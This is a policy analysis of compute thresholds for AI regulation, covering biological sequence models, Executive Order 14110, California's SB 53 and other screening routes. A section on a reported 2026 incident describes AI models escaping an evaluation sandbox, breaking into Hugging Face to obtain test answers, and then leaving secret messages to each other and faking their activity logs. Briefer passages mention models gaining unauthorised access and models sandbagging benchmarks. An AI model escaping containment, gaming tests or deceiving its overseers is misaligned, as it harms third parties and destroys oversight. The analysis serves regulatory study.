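EvolutionaryScale's own announcement, *ESM3*, also puts the model's training compute at just over 10^24 operations. ESM3 generated a fluorescent protein that is only 58% similar to the closest known one, and training it took about a twentieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Single-purpose tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, need even less. Epoch AI found that the largest of these tools use about a tenth as much compute as the largest protein language models.

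A much larger biological model could still fall outside the EU's cutoff, because Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) notes that the AI Act mentions biological risks in connection with general-purpose models. Executive Order 14110 defined its main target, the "dual-use foundation model", in a similar way. A Commerce Department proposal in the Federal Register (2024) defines such a model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in a wide range of contexts. The larger version of Evo 2 has enough parameters, but a model that handles only DNA would hardly meet the last condition. Lowering a general cutoff would not bring in models that these definitions exclude.

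### What the concern is and what tests have found

A model that can design useful proteins or genomes might also help someone design a toxin or make a pathogen more dangerous. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that these models may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a separate policy response. A chatbot might help a novice follow known methods, which is the kind of help that Hong and colleagues tested. A specialised biological model is more useful to someone who already has laboratory skills, and might help them make something that doesn't exist in nature.

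According to *From prompts to genomes*, researchers have already used DNA models to produce viable viruses that infect only bacteria and differ substantially from natural ones. The article cautions that a plausible sequence may not work as a genome, since a virus also has to package its genome and depends on its host. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes work with Evo 1 and a version with 50% more pre-training. The extended version took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, one five-thousandth of 10^26, and the researchers still obtained new genes that worked.

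Evo 2's developers published one of the few safety tests of a large biological model. They excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, from its training data. In tests, the model's scores for mutated proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins work in the laboratory. When testers prompted it to write such proteins, the results were effectively random. The model with the most training compute in the table was therefore close to useless for both tasks. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a specific task could undo the protection, and anyone can attempt this because the weights are public.

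Most developers don't run such tests. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024 and finds a documented risk assessment for 2.5% of them, or about 30. General-purpose frontier models account for 60% of those, so only about a dozen specialised models had one. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* likewise argues that we lack basic measurements of what biological models can do. Without them, nobody can estimate what share of the dangerous ones a cutoff would miss.

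### The 10^23 line in Executive Order 14110

The executive order set a lower cutoff of 10^23 operations for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" (Federal Register, 2023), meaning strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins. Developers of models above this cutoff had the same reporting duties as those above the general cutoff of 10^26 operations.

The drafters gave no reason in the provision for setting the biological line a thousand times lower. One plausible reason is that they set each line slightly above the compute used by most of the largest models of its kind. When the order appeared in October 2023, GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, was among the largest general-purpose models, while most of the leading biological models had used between 10^22 and 10^23. Lower compute needs would justify only part of the reduction. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that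 specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, which would put an equivalent line at 10^24. The drafters may have wanted extra caution because a biological model is more directly connected to the harm they feared than a chatbot of the same size.

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, an early-2024 survey of nearly a hundred models, found only one above the cutoff, xTrimoPGLM, and more than a dozen others within a factor of ten of it. The reporting rule that the Commerce Department later proposed probably would not have applied to xTrimoPGLM, because researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap built it, and the rule covered only people and organisations in the United States or under its laws.

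ESM3, from an American developer, was the second, at ten times the cutoff. Evo 2 came out in 2025, after the order had ended. Its smaller version has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb took 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP. That is so close to the cutoff that, had the order still been in force, rounding could have decided whether the developers had to report the model. Nobody knows how many models would be above the cutoff now, because Epoch AI has compute estimates for only a small subset of the 1,196 models in its newer survey. The highest estimates are around 10^24 FLOP.

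The cutoff for biological models never became part of a regulation. The Commerce Department's proposed rule of September 2024 contained only the 10^26 cutoff and left biological models to "a separate survey". The revocation came four months later.

### Would a separate cutoff for biology work?

Heim and Koessler say they are uncertain about cutoffs for biology and offer only initial thoughts. They would judge a cutoff for a single field by the same two considerations as a general one. The more important is whether risk in that field rises strongly with training compute. The other is how many developers would exceed the cutoff, since a rule that covers too many may be impractical.

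They doubt that single-task tools such as AlphaFold 2 meet either condition. Researchers haven't established scaling laws for these tools, data quality matters far more than for general-purpose models, and many developers can afford the compute. A cutoff could make more sense for language models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3, but research on how these models scale was also scarce in 2024.

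Some evidence suggests that compute does matter for the sequence models. EvolutionaryScale reports that larger versions of ESM3 solve harder protein-design problems. Evo 2 used about 180 times as much training compute as Evo 1. When Brixi and colleagues gave each model the start of a bacterium's genome to continue, nearly 70% of the genes Evo 2 generated resembled known protein families, compared with 18% for Evo 1. The two models also differ in design and training data, so the gap can't be attributed to compute alone. These results also measure general skill with biological sequences, which is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is.

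#### Data as a better predictor

The main objection to a biological compute cutoff is that training data may predict risk better than compute does. Epoch AI concludes that progress in biological AI depends more on data availability and quality than on compute, and suspects that compute matters even less for capabilities that could be misused. Evo 2's safety tests support this. Its developers made it perform worse on human viruses by leaving out some of the training data, although its training compute was the highest of any biological model they listed.

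Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter DNA model on a billion more letters takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than one two-thousandth of 10^23. If those letters came from the right source, the model could gain an ability that a much larger one lacks. A compute cutoff could then rank the two models in the wrong order, and changing the cutoff would not correct this. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's survey are fine-tuned versions of existing ones.

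Some proposals therefore take account of the data. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) recommends starting with two groups of biological models:

- models trained with very large amounts of compute, for example more than 10^26 operations, on very large quantities of biological data
- models trained with less compute on especially sensitive biological data that is not widely accessible

The compute figure for the first group is too high to catch any model known today, since Evo 2 would have needed 44 times as much compute to reach it. In practice, only the data criterion would catch any models.

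Epoch AI's survey gives an idea of how many models such a criterion might flag. Of the 1,009 models with information about their training data, 38 used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Evaluators could probably test 38 models, though many would be harmless, because scientists also use this data to track variants and design vaccines. It is hard to check which models meet the criterion, because data centres' records don't show what a customer trained on and only 46% of the surveyed models have public training data.

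#### Deciding what counts as a biological model

A separate cutoff also needs a definition of the field, and "primarily biological sequence data" leaves large gaps. Galactica, a language model trained with over 10^23 operations, learned partly from protein and gene databases, but it probably fell outside the biological cutoff because most of its training data was ordinary text. Epoch AI points out that a 10^25 FLOP model, which typically trains on around ten trillion tokens, could be trained on every known protein sequence and still not count as primarily biological. At 300 tokens each, the roughly 7 billion known sequences would add up to 2.1 trillion tokens, about a fifth of the total.

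A developer could exploit the definition by adding ordinary text to the training data. ESM3 was trained on 771 billion tokens. If its developer had added slightly more than that in ordinary text, training compute would have roughly doubled, to about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, but the applicable cutoff would have risen from 10^23 to 10^26. Legislators could prevent this by counting only the compute spent on biological data. That rule would catch ESM3 with or without the added text, but it would also flag many general-purpose models, since a 10^25 FLOP training run reaches 10^23 if just 1% of its compute is spent on biological data.

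The word "sequence" excludes models trained only on other kinds of data. Small-molecule design, which includes drug design, is one of the two largest categories in Epoch AI's survey, and the database these models use most describes chemicals rather than DNA or proteins. A model that could design a new poison might therefore not have been trained on any biological sequences. A broader definition, such as "biological or chemical data", would include these models but would also cover much of the pharmaceutical industry.

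#### Who would have to pay

A cutoff for biological models would affect universities, which a high general cutoff spares, because universities produce most of the publicly documented models in the field. Training with 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. Epoch AI's figures imply a higher cost, but still less than $1 million. A $1 million evaluation could therefore cost more than the model's training computation, up to 14 times as much.

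The number of flagged models would also grow. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading protein language models has grown 3.7-fold a year since 2021. At that rate, developers using a tenth of the cutoff compute would reach the cutoff in about 21 months. About a dozen models were close to it in early 2024, and their successors could have been above it by late 2025.

A biological cutoff is worth having if it triggers only a short test. Evo 2's developers ran their checks on computers, using existing laboratory measurements, which is much cheaper than an eight-week laboratory trial. A regulator could require similar checks for every sequence model above 10^23 FLOP and pay for them when the developer is a university. This would cover the most capable sequence models while there are few of them. It would miss most single-task tools, small models trained on sensitive data, and fine-tuned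 versions if the cutoff counts only the compute used for fine-tuning. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compatible approach for audits, with several thresholds that are each sufficient on their own. One would cover general capabilities, and others would cover particular areas of risk.

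## Examining a recorded miss: California's SB 53 in 2026

Few developers of biological models have tested how dangerous their models are, and regulators rarely know this for certain about general-purpose models either. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into another company's servers, which showed that they were dangerous. According to a state official, California's SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The text of the law suggests that this apparent miss had a cause other than the compute cutoff.

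### The break-in and the state's answer

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the company had switched off the filters that normally block cyber attacks and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The models exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and five days later OpenAI attributed it to GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. The attack injured no one and did limited financial damage.

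On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, told a state Assembly hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported the remark and the office's statement that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. SB 53 has one test for a model's training compute and another for the seriousness of an event, and "threshold" could refer to either.

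### Four kinds of reportable incident

Under SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, a developer must report any "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models. A report is due only if the model took more than 10^26 operations to train and the event is one of four kinds.

| Kind of incident | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No |
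| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, the harm was far too small |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour | Disputed |

The second kind comes close in one respect. OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists both. But the definition also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

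According to a September 2025 committee analysis from the California State Assembly, the reporting system is meant to track "severe or high-risk events". Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident exclude high-risk events that have not yet hurt anyone. Arnold and Llerena point out that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words. The break-in therefore raises the same problem in all three states.

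The fourth kind is the only one that doesn't require actual harm, and its conditions are harder to apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI ran. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exclusion fits the text better. The law excludes only a test designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking.

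In July, it was unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena noted that the models might just have used every available means to solve the task. The evidence of deception has since become stronger. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation, which Mission Local reports found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Snow had testified more than two weeks before the investigation was published.

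The last condition, that the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, is probably the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that most capability improvements make a model's actions more consequential, and that this incident fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. A prosecutor could reply that the condition concerns risk rather than harm, and that the models had carried out, on a small scale, two of the acts in the law's definition. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but a court could disagree with it.

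Arnold and Llerena also object that the fourth kind makes reporting depend on whether a model deceived anyone and what its behaviour implies about future risk. Officials often can't judge either until they have the details that a report would contain. Since a report is little burden on the developer, Arnold and Llerena would require one for a much wider range of events, including unexpected behaviour and security failures.

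### Did the compute definition exclude it too?

None of these accounts gives the training compute of either model. GPT-5 took less compute than its predecessor, so it isn't safe to assume that OpenAI's strongest models exceed 10^26 FLOP.

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, called it "no secret" that no frontier company met SB 53's thresholds when the law passed. Mission Local interprets "thresholds" as the level of threat that makes an incident reportable. If she meant the compute cutoff, her remark conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that Grok-3 had passed 10^26 FLOP seven months before the governor signed the law.

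It is still possible to tell which part of the law mattered, by changing one part at a time.

| Change to SB 53 | Would OpenAI have had to report the break-in? |
|---|---|
| None | No, on the state's reading |
| Lower the compute cutoff to 10^25 | No, because the event still isn't a critical safety incident |
| Make any loss of control reportable, even without injury | Yes, if either model took more than 10^26 operations |
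| Make both changes | Yes, if either model took more than 10^25 operations |

SB 53's incident definition excluded the break-in regardless of the models' training compute. The compute definition may also have excluded it, but the outcome would have been the same without that definition. The 2026 dispute over a 10^25 compute cutoff therefore has no bearing on this case.

SB 53 also did not exclude the break-in for happening inside OpenAI before one of the models was released. The law requires public transparency reports only when a developer makes a model available to others, but it does not limit incident reports this way. The incident reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. The law may have a narrower gap for unfinished models. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model that escapes after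 6 × 10^25, halfway through a larger run, arguably isn't a frontier model yet.

### Proposals for changing the law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but a month after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law. It wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, including conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The break-in would fit that description. An expert quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suggests that the request could also help OpenAI by burdening its competitors. If the new duties applied only to frontier models as SB 53 defines them, competitors would escape that burden by keeping their training compute below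 10^26 FLOP.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in because it could trigger state action in several ways.

The state's own review came out in November, as the Government Operations Agency's report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The official summary, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists these recommendations:

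- The state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies should have to report more kinds of safety incident and have verified plans for shutting down their models. The state should be able to order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should be able to cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

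Expanding incident reporting addresses the part of the law that excluded the break-in. The summary does not recommend a different compute cutoff, but standards for "all AI companies", taken literally, would apply to developers whose models are all below 10^26 FLOP. Changing the incident definition would not achieve that. Independent testing at every stage could hardly cover every AI company in the state, so legislators would still need a way to choose which models to test, and the summary does not define the "powerful AI models" it refers to.

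The state was still able to act once it knew about the hack, even though OpenAI had no duty to report it. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The state also lost little time, because OpenAI came forward within days of Hugging Face's announcement, but it can't count on such prompt disclosure. In September, Reuters tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in which agents had hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover that incident either.

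### Why the same event was reportable in Europe

OpenAI also disclosed the break-in to the European Commission's AI Office. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the EU's AI Act, but they warn that future incidents may not be. The EU's compute cutoff is a tenth of California's, which is an obvious possible explanation for the difference.

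Suppose first that at least one of the models took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. That model is above both cutoffs, so the cutoffs can't explain why only one law required a report. Now suppose that both took between 10^25 and 10^26. Only the EU's cutoff then covers them, and the difference in cutoffs would be enough to produce different results. But California would have reached the same answer with the EU's cutoff, because its incident definition excludes the event anyway. (If both took less than 10^25, the EU's reporting duty would apply only if the Commission had designated one of them.)

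The difference in incident definitions is therefore the better explanation. Article 3(49) of the AI Act counts serious harm to property as a serious incident, along with breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. It sets no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion. It can therefore cover more break-ins that injure nobody, although a future one that causes none of the listed serious harms could still fall outside it.

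### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

The stronger evidence against California's cutoff is Sam McCandlish's December disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

SB 53's duties apply model by model. Anthropic may well be a frontier developer because of its largest models, but SB 53 does not require it to publish a transparency report for a Claude model below the cutoff or to report an incident involving one. If such a model escaped and killed someone, the incident would meet every part of the law's definition except the compute requirement. Under the law, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents with smaller models. Unlike in the Hugging Face case, the compute definition alone would decide the outcome.

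The legislature expected that the cutoff might miss some risky models, but it expected those models to be behind the frontier. Its finding about future risk from such models also mentions smaller companies, and another finding calls for tracking the frontier without burdening the smaller companies behind it. Both findings treat a company's size as a guide to whether its models are at the frontier. McCandlish's disclosure concerns a large company whose models were at the frontier but below the cutoff. Governor Newsom raised a related worry when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. According to KQED, he warned that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". He signed SB 53, which has a cutoff of 10^26 operations, a year later.

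McCandlish's statement leaves out much of what a regulator would need, including the total training compute for individual models. Nobody can tell from it whether a given model used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which a cutoff of 10^25 would catch, or a tenth of that, which it might miss. Outsiders also can't tell whether the Claude models that gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in 2026 were among those below the cutoff.

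The statement also doesn't describe the accounting method. The figures reportedly include post-training, but it is unclear how Anthropic counts a model built on an earlier one. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for post-training to produce one model, then trains that model with another 2 × 10^25 to produce its successor. SB 53 counts a developer's modifications to a preceding model, so the successor's total is 1.1 × 10^26. A company that counted only the pre-training and the latest round would report 9 × 10^25. It is also unclear whether the figures include the compute used to generate training data. A different method could therefore move some models across the 10^26 cutoff, though probably not those well below it.

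Even complete figures would not show that these models are dangerous. They count as misses if the screen is meant to catch the most capable models, but if it is meant to catch models with a specific capability, someone would have to test them for that capability before counting any as a miss.

### One incident and the cutoff's sensitivity

The Hugging Face break-in has the opposite limitation, because the capability is well established but the training compute is unknown. If training the two models took more than 10^26 FLOP, the cutoff flagged them correctly and the failure came afterwards. SB 53 required no independent evaluation of them and, on the state's reading, no report of the attack. If it took less, both models are false negatives.

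If we knew the two models' training compute, we could tell whether they were above the cutoff, but we would still know little about the cutoff's sensitivity in general. If both were above it, the estimated sensitivity would be 2 out of 2, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 100%. If both were below, it would be 0 out of 2, with an interval from 0% to 84%. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the models as independent draws from all dangerous models, when both came from one company and took part in the same attack.

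More mandatory reports under SB 53 would not show how many dangerous models the cutoff misses, because developers have to report incidents only if they involve models above 10^26 FLOP. Every dangerous model in those reports will be one that the cutoff flagged, so the estimated sensitivity would be 100% even if the cutoff had missed many others. American customs officers avoided this mistake by also opening containers that their system had not rated as high risk. In California, evidence about smaller models would have to come from voluntary reports by developers or from members of the public, who can also file reports under the law.

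## Adding other routes to evaluation for models below the cutoff

California accepts voluntary reports about models below 10^26 FLOP, but SB 53 does not require anyone to evaluate the reported models. If such a report led to an evaluation, a dangerous model could be evaluated without exceeding the compute cutoff. A high benchmark score or a very large number of users could also trigger an evaluation. Each additional route can raise the detection ceiling, because the ceiling depends on how many dangerous models reach the second stage.

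### Two first-stage tests joined by "or"

Suppose a regulator evaluates any model that exceeds the compute cutoff or that an additional test refers. Let Sa be the additional test's sensitivity. A dangerous model now escapes evaluation only if both tests miss it. If they err independently, this happens to a share (1 − Se1) × (1 − Sa) of dangerous models, so

first-stage sensitivity = 1 − (1 − Se1) × (1 − Sa).

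Specificity falls, because a harmless model avoids evaluation only if both tests pass it. If the additional test passes a share Spa of harmless models, and the tests again err independently,

first-stage specificity = Sp1 × Spa.

The first formula also gives the 97% sensitivity that Pokharel and colleagues found when they retested the negatives in their Covid simulation.

In the example with 400 models, the higher cutoff misses 10 of the 20 dangerous ones. If an additional test refers half of those 10 (Sa = 0.50), 15 dangerous models reach the evaluators, who catch 12. Lowering the cutoff had the same result, but the two remedies send different numbers of harmless models to evaluation. The last column of the table assumes that the additional test clears 95% of harmless models.

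| | Higher cutoff alone | Lower cutoff | Higher cutoff or additional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models evaluated | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Harmless models evaluated | 19 | 76 | 37 |
| Total evaluations | 29 | 91 | 52 |
| Dangerous models caught | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Harmless models wrongly held back | about 1 | about 4 | about 2 |

The additional test requires 39 fewer evaluations than the lower cutoff. It still requires fewer as long as it refers fewer than 57 of the 361 harmless models below the higher cutoff, or about 16%. But somebody has to run it on all 371 unflagged models. At the invented price of $1 million per evaluation, the test saves money only if it costs less than about $105,000 per model.

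The additional test should be judged by how well it works on models the cutoff misses, which its overall sensitivity may not reveal. Suppose a test finds 10 of the 20 dangerous models, but 8 of those are above the cutoff. It adds only two models to the evaluators' list, and the ceiling rises to 60%. A test that found 5 above the cutoff and 5 below would raise it to 75%, and one that found 2 above and 8 below would raise it to 90%. A regulator should therefore look for routes that do not depend on a model's size.

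Several weak routes together can refer as many missed dangerous models as one better route. If three independent routes each refer 20% of the missed dangerous models and 2% of the harmless ones, together they refer about half of the missed models (1 − 0.8³ = 49%) and about 21 harmless ones. In practice, the routes would probably overlap, since a popular model is also more likely to attract complaints.

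### Which missed models each route can find

Designation by a regulator, incident reports and wide use can in principle trigger evaluation of any kind of model, provided somebody notices it. Benchmarks and descent from a flagged model cover a narrower range of models.

| Kind of missed model | Cheap benchmark | Descent from a flagged model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with better methods or data | Yes | No |
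| Distilled from a larger model | Usually | Yes, if the developer discloses the teacher |
| Improved by extensive post-training | Yes | Only if the starting model was above the cutoff |
| Dangerous when given a lot of computation to answer | Only with a large token budget | No |
| Fine-tuned, merged or compressed | If somebody tests the new version | Yes |
| System of models and tools | Only if the test covers the whole system | If one of its models was above the cutoff |
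| Specialised biological model | Only with a test made for such models | Rarely |

### A cheap benchmark for smaller models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with standard scoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that capability evaluations vary widely in the resources they take and the strength of their evidence. Weak evidence is enough to refer a model below the cutoff for evaluation, since evaluators will then examine it properly.

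Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest measuring capabilities with a single index that combines results from many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ideally, they would include some private benchmarks to make the index harder for developers to game. They aim to slow the most advanced companies, but a regulator could use a similar index to refer models below the compute cutoff for evaluation. One reasonable threshold for referral is the lowest score of any model that evaluators have already found dangerous.

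Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. That definition would be a poor threshold for a screen meant to detect a fixed capability. The threshold would rise every year, and the regulator would stop referring models that are as dangerous as those it used to refer.

The developer can run a benchmark as soon as training ends, and an outside body can repeat it before release. A benchmark takes far less labour than an evaluation, though a large token budget makes it more expensive. A general index can miss a narrow skill, such as hacking in a small model fine-tuned for it. Separate tests for hacking and biology would help, but they would refer more harmless models to evaluation. If each test cleared 95% of harmless models, the two together would refer about 35 of the 361 harmless models below the cutoff, compared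 with 18 for a single test.

A developer that wants to avoid evaluation can also train its model to score badly. But developers usually want to advertise high scores to customers, and a regulator can compare the two sets of results.

A model's loss at the end of pre-training is an even earlier measure, and it can reveal a model that has got unusually good results from little compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. But he argues that limits based on loss would be easy to game, would miss much of what makes models capable, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A referral test based on loss would also miss capabilities gained after pre-training, because the loss does not change when reinforcement learning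 makes a model better at hacking.

### Designation by a regulator

Under Article 51(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can classify a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientific experts. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to the Act's "high-impact capabilities". Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission has to consider:

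- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes such as estimated cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users
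- the number of registered end users

Apart from the threshold of 10,000 business users, the annex sets no minimum scores or weights, so the Commission can respond to kinds of models that legislators did not foresee. For example, a distilled model with few parameters could qualify because of its benchmark results. However, this flexibility makes it hard for developers to predict the Commission's decision.

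Designation usually comes late, because officials have to learn about a model and gather evidence before they can act. Investigating only a few models takes little work, but officials can then identify only those few. The legal test is also geared towards the most capable models, so a dangerous model that is far behind its rivals might not qualify unless the Commission relied on its impact.

The provider of a designated model also takes on all the Article 55 duties at once and can ask for a reassessment only after six months, so the Commission will want strong evidence before designating a model. A regulator that copied this route could require less evidence if designation led only to an evaluation.

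California has no equivalent. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department recommends updated definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers the law covers. The department cannot itself add a model to the list. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change, by regulation, which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power in 2025.

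### Incidents and outside warnings

Brundage and colleagues recommend reviews after major events, such as a serious incident or a new release, in addition to periodic audits. A regulator could extend this idea to models nobody has audited by evaluating any model involved in a serious incident, regardless of its training compute. This is the only route based directly on what a model has done, so it can reveal a dangerous combination of model and tools, or a capability that appears only when a user uses a lot of computation on one task.

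Incident reports also trigger evaluation later than the other routes, since the harm may already have happened. If the developer has published the weights, a regulator cannot recall the copies. Some incidents may also go unreported. In others, the public may not know which models were responsible, as in the first days after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. An incident report should therefore be able to start an inquiry before anyone has named a model.

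Warnings from researchers or employees can arrive earlier. With the dollar figures above, an evaluation is worth doing once the odds that a model is dangerous reach about 1 to 27, so a warning with a 4% chance of being correct is enough to justify one. Competitors may file false warnings, so somebody has to read each report and discard those without specific evidence. California lets members of the public file reports, but it would also need to let officials order an evaluation.

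### Wide use

Heim and Koessler suggest combining training compute with the number of users, so that regulators catch the most widely used models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can easily count its users. The count is much less reliable for a model with published weights, because anyone can copy the model and run it privately.

Wide use tells evaluators more about how much damage a model's failure could do than about the model's capabilities. A popular homework assistant may have tens of millions of users and no ability to hack, while a dangerous fine-tuned model may be used only by one criminal group. If the target condition is a named capability, this route will refer many harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. It works better when the target condition is expected harm, which rises with the number of people exposed. Even then, the number of users is known only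 after release, so the route protects later users better than the first ones.

### Descent from a flagged model

A developer normally knows before training begins whether it will start from an existing model or train on the outputs of one. A rule based on these earlier models can therefore apply as early as a compute cutoff. The developer would declare its starting model and any teacher models, which takes almost no effort, and the regulator would refer the new model for evaluation if one of those had been flagged.

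Flagged models could have too many descendants to evaluate. If each of the 29 flagged models in the example had 20 descendants, the rule would require 580 evaluations. Limiting the rule to descendants of the 9 models the evaluators held back would reduce this to 180, but would miss descendants of the two dangerous models they wrongly cleared.

The regulator could also distinguish between ways of making a new model. The Center for Data Innovation mentions quantisation and pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters, among the ways to make a smaller model that keeps much of a larger one's behaviour. A compressed model is rarely more capable than the original, so a convincing clearance of the original can usually cover it. Further training on hacking or virus data can add a capability that the original lacked, so it justifies a new test even if evaluators cleared the original.

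This route fails when a developer hides which model its own was distilled from, and a developer that copied a competitor's model without permission has a reason to hide it. Similar answers from two models may raise suspicion but don't prove that one learned from the other. New York's original clause on distilled models was a version of this route, but the 2026 amendments removed it.

### Should capability tests replace the compute cutoff?

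If a regulator can use a benchmark to find dangerous models of any size, it might not need to count compute. The Center for Data Innovation argued in August 2026 that Congress should direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. The body would consult companies and update the definition regularly. Under a compute definition, models with identical capabilities may face different rules, which is hard to defend if the law is about what models can do.

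The growth of reasoning training strengthens this argument. Epoch AI estimated in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025) that training OpenAI's o1 to reason had taken less than 10% as much compute as pre-training GPT-4o, yet such training had been increasing capabilities very efficiently. Epoch AI warned that if this continued at larger scales, a future model could far exceed the capabilities a cutoff was meant to capture while using a fraction of the compute. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models is consistent with that warning.

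Heim and Koessler agree that capability evaluations are a better guide to risk than training compute, and so is effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in methods. They still prefer training compute for the first filter because it is easier to measure and available before training. SB 53 likewise calls for California's technology department to prefer definitions that developers can apply early and simply, and that outsiders can verify.

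Heim and Koessler also want to spare small developers, as a high compute cutoff does. If the law defined frontier models only by their capabilities, a university with a small model might have to test it just to find out whether the law applied.

Replacing the compute cutoff also wastes some of the information a regulator has. In the example, a benchmark with a sensitivity of 50%, used alone in the first stage, would find 10 dangerous models, and evaluators would catch 8 of them, no more than with the higher cutoff alone. With both the benchmark and the cutoff, the first stage would find 15 and evaluators would catch 12. To match that without the cutoff, the benchmark would need a sensitivity of 75%. It might reach this sooner for hacking, where a computer can often check whether an attack worked, than for biological weapons.

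#### A lower compute floor for the benchmark

A regulator can instead keep a compute floor, below which developers do not have to run even the benchmark. The dollar figures used earlier suggest where it might go. Suppose the benchmark costs $50,000, refers half of the dangerous models and passes 95% of the harmless ones. For each harmless model, the expected cost is $50,000 for the benchmark plus a 5% chance of an evaluation and its possible mistake, which adds $75,000. For each dangerous model, the two stages prevent 0.50 × 0.80 × $50 million, or $20 million, of expected harm. The benchmark is worth running when the odds of danger are above

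$125,000 / $20 million = 1 to 160.

Evaluating every model directly was worthwhile only with at least one dangerous model for about every 27 harmless ones. Running the benchmark first is worthwhile even when dangerous models are much rarer. In the group below the lower cutoff, with 5 dangerous models and 304 harmless ones, direct evaluation had a net cost of $256 million, while running the benchmark first gives a net benefit of about $62 million.

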